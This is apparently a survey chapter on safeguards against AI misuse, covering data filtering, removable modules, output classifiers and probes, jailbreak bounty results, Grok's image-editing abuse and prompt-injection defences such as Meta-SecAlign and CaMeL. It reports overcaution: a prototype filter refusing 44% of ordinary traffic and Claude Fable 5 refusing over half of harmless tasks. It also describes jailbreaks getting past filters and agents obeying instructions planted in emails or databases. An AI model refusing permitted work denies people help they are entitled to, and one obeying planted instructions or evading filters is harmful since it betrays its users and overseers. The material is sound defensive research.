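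Safeguards may be somewhat more expensive to undo in larger models. Computation per token grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so training on the same 305 million tokens would cost about $5,000 for a model 100 times larger. Evidence conflicts on whether larger models also need more tokens relative to their training. Larger protein models did, but Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed fewer. Even a $5,000 cost would deter only people with little money or commitment.

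Filtering is therefore most useful against people who download a model and use it unchanged, or who fine-tune it for something else. It also slows an attacker who has no good dataset. An organised, well-funded group that includes a biologist could probably get past it.

### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Filtering has two other drawbacks that recent methods try to fix. It works badly when the classifier misses many documents, and it produces only one model. A developer who also wants to offer biologists a complete version has to train it separately or teach the filtered model the missing material later.

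In Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, the proposed solution is to let the model learn the dangerous knowledge in a small, known part of its weights and delete that part before release. They reserve a few units in every layer and treat the training text in three ways:

- For text labelled as dangerous, the training program updates only the reserved weights.
- For text labelled as safe, it switches the reserved weights off, so the model learns to manage without them.
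- For unlabelled text, it trains the whole model normally.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method tolerates missed documents because the reserved weights become specialised. Most of what the model learns from an unlabelled document on the dangerous subject goes into the weights that already deal with that subject. Shilov and colleagues tested this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the dangerous knowledge. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. The leak was smaller in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

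They also tried to remove biology knowledge from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. An attacker needed 350 training steps, or 92 million tokens, to restore it. The attacker needed as many steps against a model trained with a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, but only 50 against a common unlearning method. The new method matched strict filtering while keeping the articles on related subjects, but the model needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general ability.

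Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects. They added separate small modules to each layer for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. A developer can switch any combination of the four on or off, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model. A company could release the weights without the risky modules and keep the complete model on its servers for approved users.

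In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. In a comparison with five versions, filtering took five times as much computation because each version needed its own training run.

The modules had the clearest advantage when only half the training text had labels. Roland and colleagues measured what share of an ordinary model's training would produce the same ability in the removed subjects. The share was 85% with filtering and 60% with modules, so even the better method left a lot of the knowledge in place. When all the text had labels, the simpler approach of training the main model on filtered text and then adding a separate adapter for each subject worked about as well. But performance fell when they switched on several adapters together, which did not happen with the modules.

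These results give little evidence of how well the method would withstand a determined attacker. Roland and colleagues tested recovery with only about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect larger attacks to restore some of the knowledge. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chatbot. A model without its biology module could presumably still use a biology paper in its prompt, as a filtered model can.

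### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

DETER, which Glarou and Jaggi developed in November 2026, uses the documents that a filter removes. They chose medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge and filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, changing the weights to make that text less likely. Gradient ascent often damages general abilities when used on a finished model, but here the ordinary steps in between kept repairing the damage.

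They then counted how many tokens of medical research an attacker needed before the model predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did.

| Parameters | Filtering documents | Filtering tokens | Filtering, then unlearning | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
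| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

DETER's advantage over document filtering grew from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. General ability changed little, although the largest model lost slightly more of its ability in biology than with document filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi also tested six other, more complex ways of suppressing the text, most of which specified what the model should predict instead. None worked as well as making the medical text less likely.

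Training programs keep a running record of recent updates to decide how far to move each weight. When both kinds of step shared one record, medical ability seemed to fall much further, so a developer who tested only the finished model, without attacking it, would have chosen that version. But nearly all of the extra drop disappeared within the first few steps of an attack, and sharing the record also did much more damage to the model's ability in biology.

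DETER is still very cheap to undo in absolute terms. The 2.09 million tokens are about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data. At the speed and price assumed for the protein models, processing them would take less than a minute and cost about four cents.

The two studies measured different things, so this does not mean that DETER is weaker than the filter in *Deep Ignorance*. Predicting medical prose depends partly on vocabulary and style, which a model can pick up quickly, whereas answering exam questions requires particular facts. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest models, DETER still left the models worse at medical questions than document filtering did, but no worse than token filtering did. The researchers have not yet combined DETER with token filtering, or tested it on a model as large as those in *Deep Ignorance*.

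## Filtering what users ask and what the model answers

Unlike a model that anyone can download, one that runs on its developer's servers can have lasting safeguards around it as well as in its weights. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, names four kinds of protection: training the model to behave well, confining it, blocking harmful use and monitoring. Engineers call this approach defence in depth, because each layer should catch some of what the others miss.

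### One request to a chatbot

Suppose a pharmacology student asks a chatbot how nerve agents affect the body. The service first checks whether the company has suspended the user, whether the user is likely to be a child, and whether the account has special permissions. Some companies switch off certain filters for biologists or security researchers they have vetted.

A filter then scores the student's prompt. The prompt mentions a chemical weapon, but pharmacology textbooks cover the subject, so a good filter lets it through. If the student had asked how to purify a nerve agent, the filter should have blocked the request before the model wrote anything.

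The model then processes the prompt and may refuse it, as it was trained to do during fine-tuning. Developers also collect successful jailbreaks and train the model to refuse them, which is known as adversarial training. This method needs examples of each kind of failure, so attackers who find a new kind have an advantage until the developer trains the model against it. Bengio and colleagues cite a project that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. They also report that chatbots are more likely to do harmful things in languages that are rare in their training data.

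Refusing a whole request is unhelpful when only part of it is dangerous. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe-completions", a form of training that rewards the model for giving the most helpful answer the safety rules allow. Asked about the effects and manufacture of a nerve agent, a model trained this way might explain only the symptoms and antidotes.

As the model writes, another filter scores the partial answer and can cut it off. This catches prompts that seem harmless but lead to dangerous answers. The service then logs the exchange. Software looks for accounts that repeatedly trigger the filters, and staff review them. A single flag is probably a false alarm, but thirty in an afternoon are worth investigating. Reviewers can suspend the account and pass any new attack to the engineers, who retrain the filters on it. Some misuse still escapes, particularly when someone spreads a harmful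 project over many harmless-looking conversations. Instructions hidden in documents need other defences, because the user is not the attacker in those cases.

### One request to an image generator

An image generator needs the same steps with different tools. After the account check, a filter checks the prompt for forbidden content and the names of real people. If the user uploads a picture to edit, the service can compare it with lists of known abuse images and run classifiers that look for children, nudity or a real person's face. Most image models cannot refuse a request in words, but a chatbot that passes requests to one can.

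The last filter examines the finished image before the user sees it. It usually cannot check the image piece by piece, as a text filter does with text, because many image generators form the whole image at once from random noise. This filter is essential because, as Friedrich and colleagues found, the same prompt can produce a safe image on one run and an unsafe one on the next.

### Turning written rules into a filter

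Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for its chatbot filters, the Constitutional Classifiers. The company began with a "constitution", a written list of content to allow and content to block (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). The version for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and household chemicals, and forbids help with acquiring, purifying or mass-producing restricted chemicals. The list of allowed content is essential for limiting wrong refusals, because a filter trained only on forbidden content could learn to block anything that mentions chemicals.

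Anthropic then turned the list into training examples. A model without refusal training wrote questions in every category and answered them, and another model removed any accidental refusals. Software translated and reworded the examples and put some in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invented new attacks, and contractors supplied harmless material. The researchers used all of this to fine-tune two classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers. When a new threat appears, they can edit the list and generate more examples without waiting for attackers to provide them.

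Chatbots display an answer while they are still writing it, so a filter that waited for the end would come too late. The answer filter therefore produces a new score after every token. If *pₖ* is the score after *k* tokens and *t* is the threshold, the service stops the answer as soon as

*pₖ* > *t*.

The filter sees only the beginning of an answer, and its score estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. One mistakenly high score is enough to cut off a harmless answer, so the highest score matters most. Sharma and colleagues therefore first trained the filter on its score at each token, then gradually switched to its highest score so far.

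### Results of the first version

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype filter and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that works on most dangerous questions in a field. The 183 who took an active part spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task. None of their 113 reports described a technique that got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. One seemed to succeed, but only because a programming error let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged the answer. Tests therefore have to cover the software around a filter as well as the filter itself.

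The emphasis is on universal jailbreaks because a weapons project has many steps, and a novice would need reliable help with nearly all of them. If an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten answers would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This figure probably overstates the protection, because the attacker may find some of the missing steps in a library.

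The researchers also ran a sample of the attackers' prompts on systems with different safeguards.

| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Trained refusal | 14% |
| Trained refusal and prompt filter | 2% |
| Trained refusal, prompt filter and answer filter | 0.5% |

The unguarded model's rate is low, probably because the attackers had reworded their questions so heavily that they were often no longer asking for anything dangerous. Training the model to refuse made little difference to these prompts, while the filters stopped nearly all of those that still worked.

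However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable. Sharma and colleagues then built a version for chemical weapons with smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed content and new thresholds. It blocked more than 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate for ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power. The increase in refusals amounts to about 19 of the 5,000 conversations tested and could be due to chance.

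In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack its filters for a week. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the web page that announced the method, reports that 339 people got past at least one of the eight questions, sending more than 300,000 messages between them. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. They had two advantages over real attackers. They could see from an automatic grader whether each answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week. In normal service Anthropic could have investigated accounts that kept triggering the filters.

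### Reading both sides of a conversation

Further testing showed that judging prompts and answers separately can miss attacks in which each looks harmless without the other. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two filters in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with an "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt.

They also found that getting past a filter can make the model less useful. On a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. But the large gap between the two attacks suggests that a better one could avoid most of the loss.

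The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older pair. To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade, in which a cheap filter reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. The cheap filter never refuses anything itself, so it can have a low threshold and raise many false alarms. In their first design it cost a third as much as the expensive filter and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the expensive filter on everything costs 1, the cascade costs

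1/3 + 0.10 ≈ 0.43.

The cheap filter accounts for 77% of this, so the researchers looked for something cheaper still. As a model processes each token, it computes thousands of numbers that represent what it has read and written so far. A linear probe combines these numbers into a score:

score = σ(*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*).

The *a*s are the model's internal numbers, the *w*s and *b* come from training the probe, and σ converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the *a*s, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

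Two adjustments in training made the probe much more accurate. The researchers averaged its score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not trigger it. They also gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful. Without this weighting, the probe would learn to score harmless opening words at around 50%, because harmful and harmless conversations can begin with the same words.

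In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the service combines their scores with nearly equal weights. The cost falls by a factor of about eight, from about 0.43 to 0.055. Anthropic puts the total at roughly 1% of the cost of running the model.

The table compares the systems. A serious break is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

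| System | Relative computing cost | Serious breaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-step cascade | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is clear, but the gain in security is less certain. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious breaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The researchers also changed the questions and payments between tests.

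Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Paid attackers also found none for the two-step cascade, but experts outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The final system may have a similar weakness that its testers lacked the skill or time to find.

Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% improvement on the 0.38% rate from 2025, but two of the intermediate systems had lower rates. A rate of 0.05% means 500 blocked requests in every million, although some of them may have been blocked correctly.

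### Figures from other developers

In a similar design from Google DeepMind, a probe consults Gemini Flash, a smaller language model, only when the probe is uncertain. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that this combination performed better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The company now uses probes in its products against people seeking help to carry out cyberattacks.

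OpenAI also uses a check that needs little compute, followed by one that needs more. Cunningham and colleagues write that the first check detects the topic, such as biology, rather than signs of a jailbreak. The pharmacology student's question might therefore go to the second check just because of its subject.

Companies test their filters in different ways, so outside tests are better for comparing the filters. The security company Gray Swan publishes its test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the chance that a jailbreak attack succeeds in one attempt. When the request is for help with chemical weapons, that chance is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. For biological weapons, it is 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon.

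### Repeated attempts

Small chances add up quickly. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

With a 1.4% chance per attempt it is 76%, and with 5.7% it is 99.7%.

Real attempts are not independent, since someone who sends the same failed prompt 100 times will mostly get the same result. Getting one harmful answer is also much easier than finding a technique that works on a whole subject, which helps explain why Anthropic's testers needed so many attempts to find a serious break.

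The same calculation shows the value of tracking blocked requests by account. If the company suspends a user after five blocked requests, an attacker's chance of success falls from 63% to about 5%. To get back to 63%, the attacker would need 20 accounts, which is harder if each one requires a phone number or a payment card.

### Why two filters can fail together

If two filters each miss 5% of harmful requests and their failures are independent, the share that gets past both is

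0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%.

The share of harmful requests that get past two filters is the first filter's miss rate multiplied by the second filter's miss rate on the requests that the first one missed. If each filter misses 5% of harmful requests and their misses are independent, 0.25% get past both. If the second filter instead misses 40% of the requests that the first one missed, 2% get past both, which is eight times as many. If it misses all of them, 5% get past both and the second filter adds no protection.

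Input and output filters often fail together. Developers may build both from related models and train them on the same examples, so both can miss harmful content in a language those examples don't include. Some requests are also hard for any filter to judge. Most importantly, attackers search for prompts that get past every layer of the system.

Cunningham and colleagues looked for this overlap in about 7,000 conversations from earlier attacks. Two classifiers built from language models ranked the attacks fairly similarly, while the probe's ranking differed more. The probe and one classifier together stopped more attacks than the two classifiers together, and used less compute. This suggests choosing a second filter that works differently from the first, even if it is no better by itself.

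Adding layers can also increase wrong refusals. If either of two filters can block a request, and each wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones, together they may wrongly block up to 0.2%. A cascade avoids this because its first filter cannot refuse anything. But anything the first filter misses never reaches the second.

### How to test a filter

Testing against a fixed list of old jailbreaks is not enough, so companies pay people to look for new ones. After its first trials, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated system it had not yet released.

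A trial's result depends partly on which questions it uses. In Anthropic's first trial, only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest. Grading is also difficult. Some participants scored well by getting long answers full of loosely related technical detail, which would have helped a real attacker much less than their scores suggested.

Testers should also try harmless requests on the same subject. If one request in 2,000 were a legitimate question about dangerous biology, a filter could refuse every one of them and still have an overall refusal rate of only 0.05%. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tests for such refusals with BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts by PhD-level experts. Some are hazardous, and others are harmless or borderline but deserve an answer. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that in late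 October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of hazardous prompts but answered only 37.3% of those that deserved an answer.

One week later it answered 56.7% of them and still refused nearly all the hazardous ones. Anthropic had changed its filters, not the model. Grok 4.7, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, went from refusing 88.5% of hazardous prompts to refusing about 80% over about a month. In an earlier comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals had risen from 46% to 74%, apparently because Google had added or tightened a separate filter. Testers therefore need to repeat their tests after every update to the model or its filters, and at intervals in between, because companies may not announce filter changes.

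It also helps to test a system with some of its safeguards switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test using requests for help in evading the safety checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The system refused every request with all its safeguards on, but an early version of the model refused only 2.1% with the separate biology filters off, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused them all. A test of the complete service would have missed this. A week after SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request even without the filters. The model's own refusals are important because jailbreaks can get past the filters, and companies sometimes switch the filters off for trusted users.

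### Grok's image editor

In early 2026, people used Grok to make large numbers of sexualised images of real people without their consent. X, Musk's social network, had built Grok's image editor into its site. As Popular AI's *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026) explains, a stranger could turn an ordinary photo from someone's post into a sexualised image and share it on the same site.

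An image service can try to stop sexualised edits of real people by checking whether the prompt asks for one, whether the upload shows a real person, and whether the finished picture is sexual. These signs are usually easier to detect than a disguised question about chemistry. Software cannot tell from a photograph whether the person consented, so the safest rule is to refuse all such edits.

Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies in November 2026. According to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), the states argue that the companies avoided safeguards when they designed and launched Grok. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) also reports an allegation that one of Grok's modes was meant to produce nudity. The courts have not yet ruled on these claims.

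In January 2026 X limited image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. This restriction makes abusers easier to identify but doesn't stop subscribers from making the same images. X then announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing. This block depends on the content of the request, regardless of who makes it.

In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok's platform. A filter on new requests does not remove images people have already made, so a company also has to run its classifiers over stored files and delete the images they flag.

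## Limiting what hidden instructions can make an AI agent do

The filters around a chatbot are meant to catch users who want something harmful. They help less when the user is honest but the harmful request comes from a stranger. This is a common problem with AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email, files and a web browser. The software around the model gives it the user's request and a list of tools. The model writes a command for one of the tools, and the software runs it and returns the result. The model then chooses its next step.

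Suppose Maya, a payroll manager, asks her AI assistant to summarise her inbox. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward the company's salary file to an outside address. This attack is called prompt injection, and it succeeds if the assistant sends the file.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text and has been fine-tuned to follow instructions. Labels can mark where Maya's request ends and the emails begin, but the labels are also text, and nothing in the model's structure forces it to follow only the request and treat the emails as data. Database developers solved a similar problem by sending commands and values through separate channels, but a language model has only one.

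The stranger does not need to know anything about Maya. Anthropic points out in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and hijack every vulnerable agent that summarises it. Any agent that can both read private data and act for its user is exposed. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that a real flaw of this kind, EchoLeak, let attackers extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking on anything.

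### Training a model to rank its sources

One defence is to train the model to follow instructions from its developer and user but treat all other text as information. Maya's assistant might then mention the stranger's request in its summary, but it would not act on it.

SecAlign does this with harmless examples. In one, the user asks for a recipe for a named dish, and the document labelled as untrusted contains the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The training program shows the model a good response (the recipe) and a bad one (an answer about yoga), and adjusts the weights to reduce

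loss = −log σ(*β*[log(*p*₊/*q*₊) − log(*p*₋/*q*₋)]).

Here *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the probabilities that the model in training gives the good and bad responses, *q*₊ and *q*₋ are the probabilities the original model gave them, and *β* controls how far the model may drift from the original. The loss falls as the recipe becomes more likely and the yoga answer less likely.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) report in *Meta-SecAlign* that applying SecAlign to a larger model made it a much worse agent. In training, SecAlign always put the planted instruction at the end of the document, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction. In an agent's prompt, the last instruction is often the user's request. When asked to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, a model trained this way produced no output.

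Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the planted instructions at the beginning instead. It uses the original model's responses as training examples, so the model does not also have to learn another model's style. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. AgentDojo simulates office, banking, messaging and travel tools, WASP tests web browsing, InjecAgent tests other tools, and AlpacaFarm tests simple instructions.

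| Measure | Unprotected | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed, AgentDojo | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, WASP | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Successful attacks, InjecAgent | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Successful attacks, AlpacaFarm, fixed attacks | 95.7% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Successful attacks, AlpacaFarm, adaptive attack | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

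Only this Llama model, which often got stuck before the extra training, improved greatly on ordinary AgentDojo tasks. Three other models lost one or two points. For one of them, Qwen3.6-27B, released in 2026, the rate of successful attacks fell from 26.7% to 2.2%. The defence needs no extra computation when the model runs, because it is applied entirely during training.

The last two rows of the table show Meta-SecAlign's main weakness. The adaptive attack used the model's weights to tune its wording, and it succeeded almost half the time on a test where fixed attacks had almost always failed. Anyone can download the weights, so a real attacker could do the same. Chen and colleagues conclude that prompt injection remains unsolved.

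The method also assumes that the software can separate trusted text from untrusted text. This is easy for Maya's summary, because every email is untrusted. It is harder if she asks the assistant to do what her accountant has requested, because she then wants it to act on an email's contents.

### Screening incoming text

Another defence is to scan each email before the model acts on it, and either remove suspicious text or warn the model. If the scan removed the stranger's line, Maya's assistant could not follow it, even if the model was prone to obeying hidden instructions.

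Many harmless emails also contain instructions, such as "please send me the March figures", so the screen has difficulty telling them apart from attacks. If Maya gets 100 emails a day and the screen wrongly flags 1% of them, she will have about 30 false alarms a month, perhaps alongside one real attack or none. A false alarm does less harm if the response is to drop one email from a summary than if it is to abandon a long task halfway through.

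Anthropic uses what it calls prompt injection probes in many of its products to inspect the results of tool commands. A probe like the one Cunningham and colleagues built for chatbot filters adds almost no computation. Anthropic tested its agents with the probes on and off, so the difference in results measures how much screening adds to the model's own resistance. These tests used only attacks, so they do not measure false alarms on ordinary email.

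### Fixed attacks and attackers that learn

In 2026 developers reported very low success rates for fixed collections of attacks. Gray Swan built one such benchmark with several developers and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. It covers 37 scenarios with 1,804 attacks that people devised in public competitions. The figures below, which Anthropic published in September, give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once.

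| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection probes. The figures leave out models that were targets in the competitions, because attacks designed for a particular model would make it look worse than the rest.

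OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of injections in outside material, according to the company's October figures, reported by Cross, so about one attack in 35 succeeded. In July, OpenAI had written in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models already scored near the top of commonly used robustness tests, so these tests could no longer guide improvement. It therefore trained an automated attacker, also called GPT-Red, to look for weaknesses the tests had missed.

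A fixed collection of attacks contains only those found earlier, usually on other models. Developers can train a new model to resist them, while a real attacker can keep changing an attack until it works. Anthropic's tests of coding agents show how much this matters. The company ran two versions of Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, on the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan had trained the older version against earlier Claude models, and it trained the newer one for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

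| Model | Older attacker | Older attacker, with probes | Newer attacker | Newer attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 2.1% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 2.4% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 0.4% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Opus 5 looked more than three times as safe as Fable 5 against the older attacker, but it was slightly less safe against the newer one. A customer who chose between them using the older test could have picked the wrong model. The probes stopped most of the newer attacker's otherwise successful attacks against three of the models, but only about a fifth of those against Sonnet 5. Even with probes, the newer attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1.

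These figures overstate the risk to Maya's inbox. Both attackers had trained on the test scenarios, whereas a stranger would not know how her assistant was set up and would probably attract attention by sending her 200 suspicious emails. The stranger could, however, practise on a similar assistant first.

The tests also suggest that a safeguard against malicious users made honest users easier to attack. When Anthropic's filters for cyberattacks or biology flag a request to Fable 5.1, an older model answers instead. In the coding tests this was usually Claude Opus 4.8, and every success by the newer attacker against Fable 5.1 came through the older model. None of the 2,826 attempts that Fable 5.1 handled itself succeeded. The comparison is not quite fair, because the filters may have sent the most dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8.

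Results also depend on how an agent perceives its surroundings. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in one coding test. When it operated a computer through the screen, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. By September, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in only 2 of 14 scenarios in a similar screen test, though Anthropic may have changed the attacker between the tests. Testers keep finding new weaknesses. The security company PromptArmor uses long office tasks in its benchmark, which its *FrontierBreach* describes as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

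### Separating the planner from the reader

Training and screening reduce the chance that Maya's assistant will forward the file, but *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that such defences offer no formal guarantee. Another approach is to design the system so that text in an email cannot add an action, even if it completely fools the model that reads it.

The programmer Simon Willison proposed using two models, one that plans and acts and another that reads untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns this into a working system. The planning model sees only Maya's request and descriptions of the tools. Before anything opens an email, it writes a short program:

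1. Read the inbox and store the messages as *mail*.
2. Have the reading model summarise *mail* and store the result as *summary*.
3. Show *summary* to Maya.

Ordinary software called an interpreter then runs the program. The stranger's line may mislead the reading model, but that model can only write a summary. The program has no step for forwarding a file, and the planning model never receives the email containing the request to forward one.

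Fixing the plan in advance is not enough for every task. Suppose Maya asks the assistant to send a colleague the file he requested. Sending a file is now part of the plan, and a planted message could try to change the file's name or the recipient's address. CaMeL therefore attaches a record to each value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal for extending the system, the record lists the value's source and who may read it. Before running each tool command, the interpreter checks these records against a written policy. A policy might allow the salary file to go only to people who already have access to it, so the interpreter would refuse to send it to a stranger.

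The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- Maya's request is genuine and contains no text pasted from an untrusted source.
- The tool descriptions are trustworthy, and the interpreter has no exploitable errors.
- The policies cover the actions that matter, and someone has written them correctly.

Even when all of these hold, an attacker can still influence what the reading model writes, because CaMeL prevents new actions but can't ensure that the information in an email is true. The summary could leave out an important message or tell Maya to ring a fraudulent phone number. If the plan says to alert her boss when an email is urgent, a stranger can set off the alert by sending an email that looks urgent.

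### What separation costs, and where it breaks

The planning model writes its program without seeing any data, so developers must describe the exact format of every tool's results in advance. Tasks are harder to plan when the next step depends on what the agent finds, and running two models adds computation.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of usefulness on 112 professional tasks that required a central agent to give jobs to specialised ones. Giving each agent CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. The loss may therefore shrink as models get better at planning, but it's still much larger than the loss from training with Meta-SecAlign.

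The researchers also found that the guarantee for a single agent does not extend to a team of agents. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked a team to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. Two agents safely handled the planted text as data. The central agent then included the summary in its message to a third agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that any team of this kind has this weakness if it has at least one untrusted source and its agents can pass on what they read.

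The multi-CaMeL defence gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. Its interpreter blocks any instruction that contains material from a tool's results. It was tested on a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams of agents, with 949 attacks on each model in each setup.

| Model | No separation | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
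| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the professional tasks, multi-CaMeL's completion rate was 3.2 points lower on average than that of running CaMeL separately in each agent, and 0.85 points lower with the two strongest models. The tests used no policies on where data may go, so they measured only the protection that comes from fixing the plan. Stricter policies could prevent more attacks but also block more legitimate work.

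Low attack success rates do not always mean good defences. Flash Lite completed only 28% of ordinary tasks on this benchmark, so it may often have been too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions. Fable 5 refused more than half of the harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the setting with attacks.

The zeros in the last row also have different meanings. GPT-5.5's zero without separation is a measurement that applies only to attacks like those tested. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating it as general immunity, since stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model in a large public trial. The zero for multi-CaMeL agrees with a proof that untrusted text cannot add an action. If its assumptions hold, the proof also covers attacks nobody has tried.

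### Restricting permissions and asking the user

Maya's assistant can summarise her inbox without being able to send email. If the mail server gives the assistant read-only access, it cannot email the salary file to anyone, however well the stranger words the request. This restriction takes almost no computation and works with any model, but Maya has to send her own emails or grant the permission again for tasks that need it.

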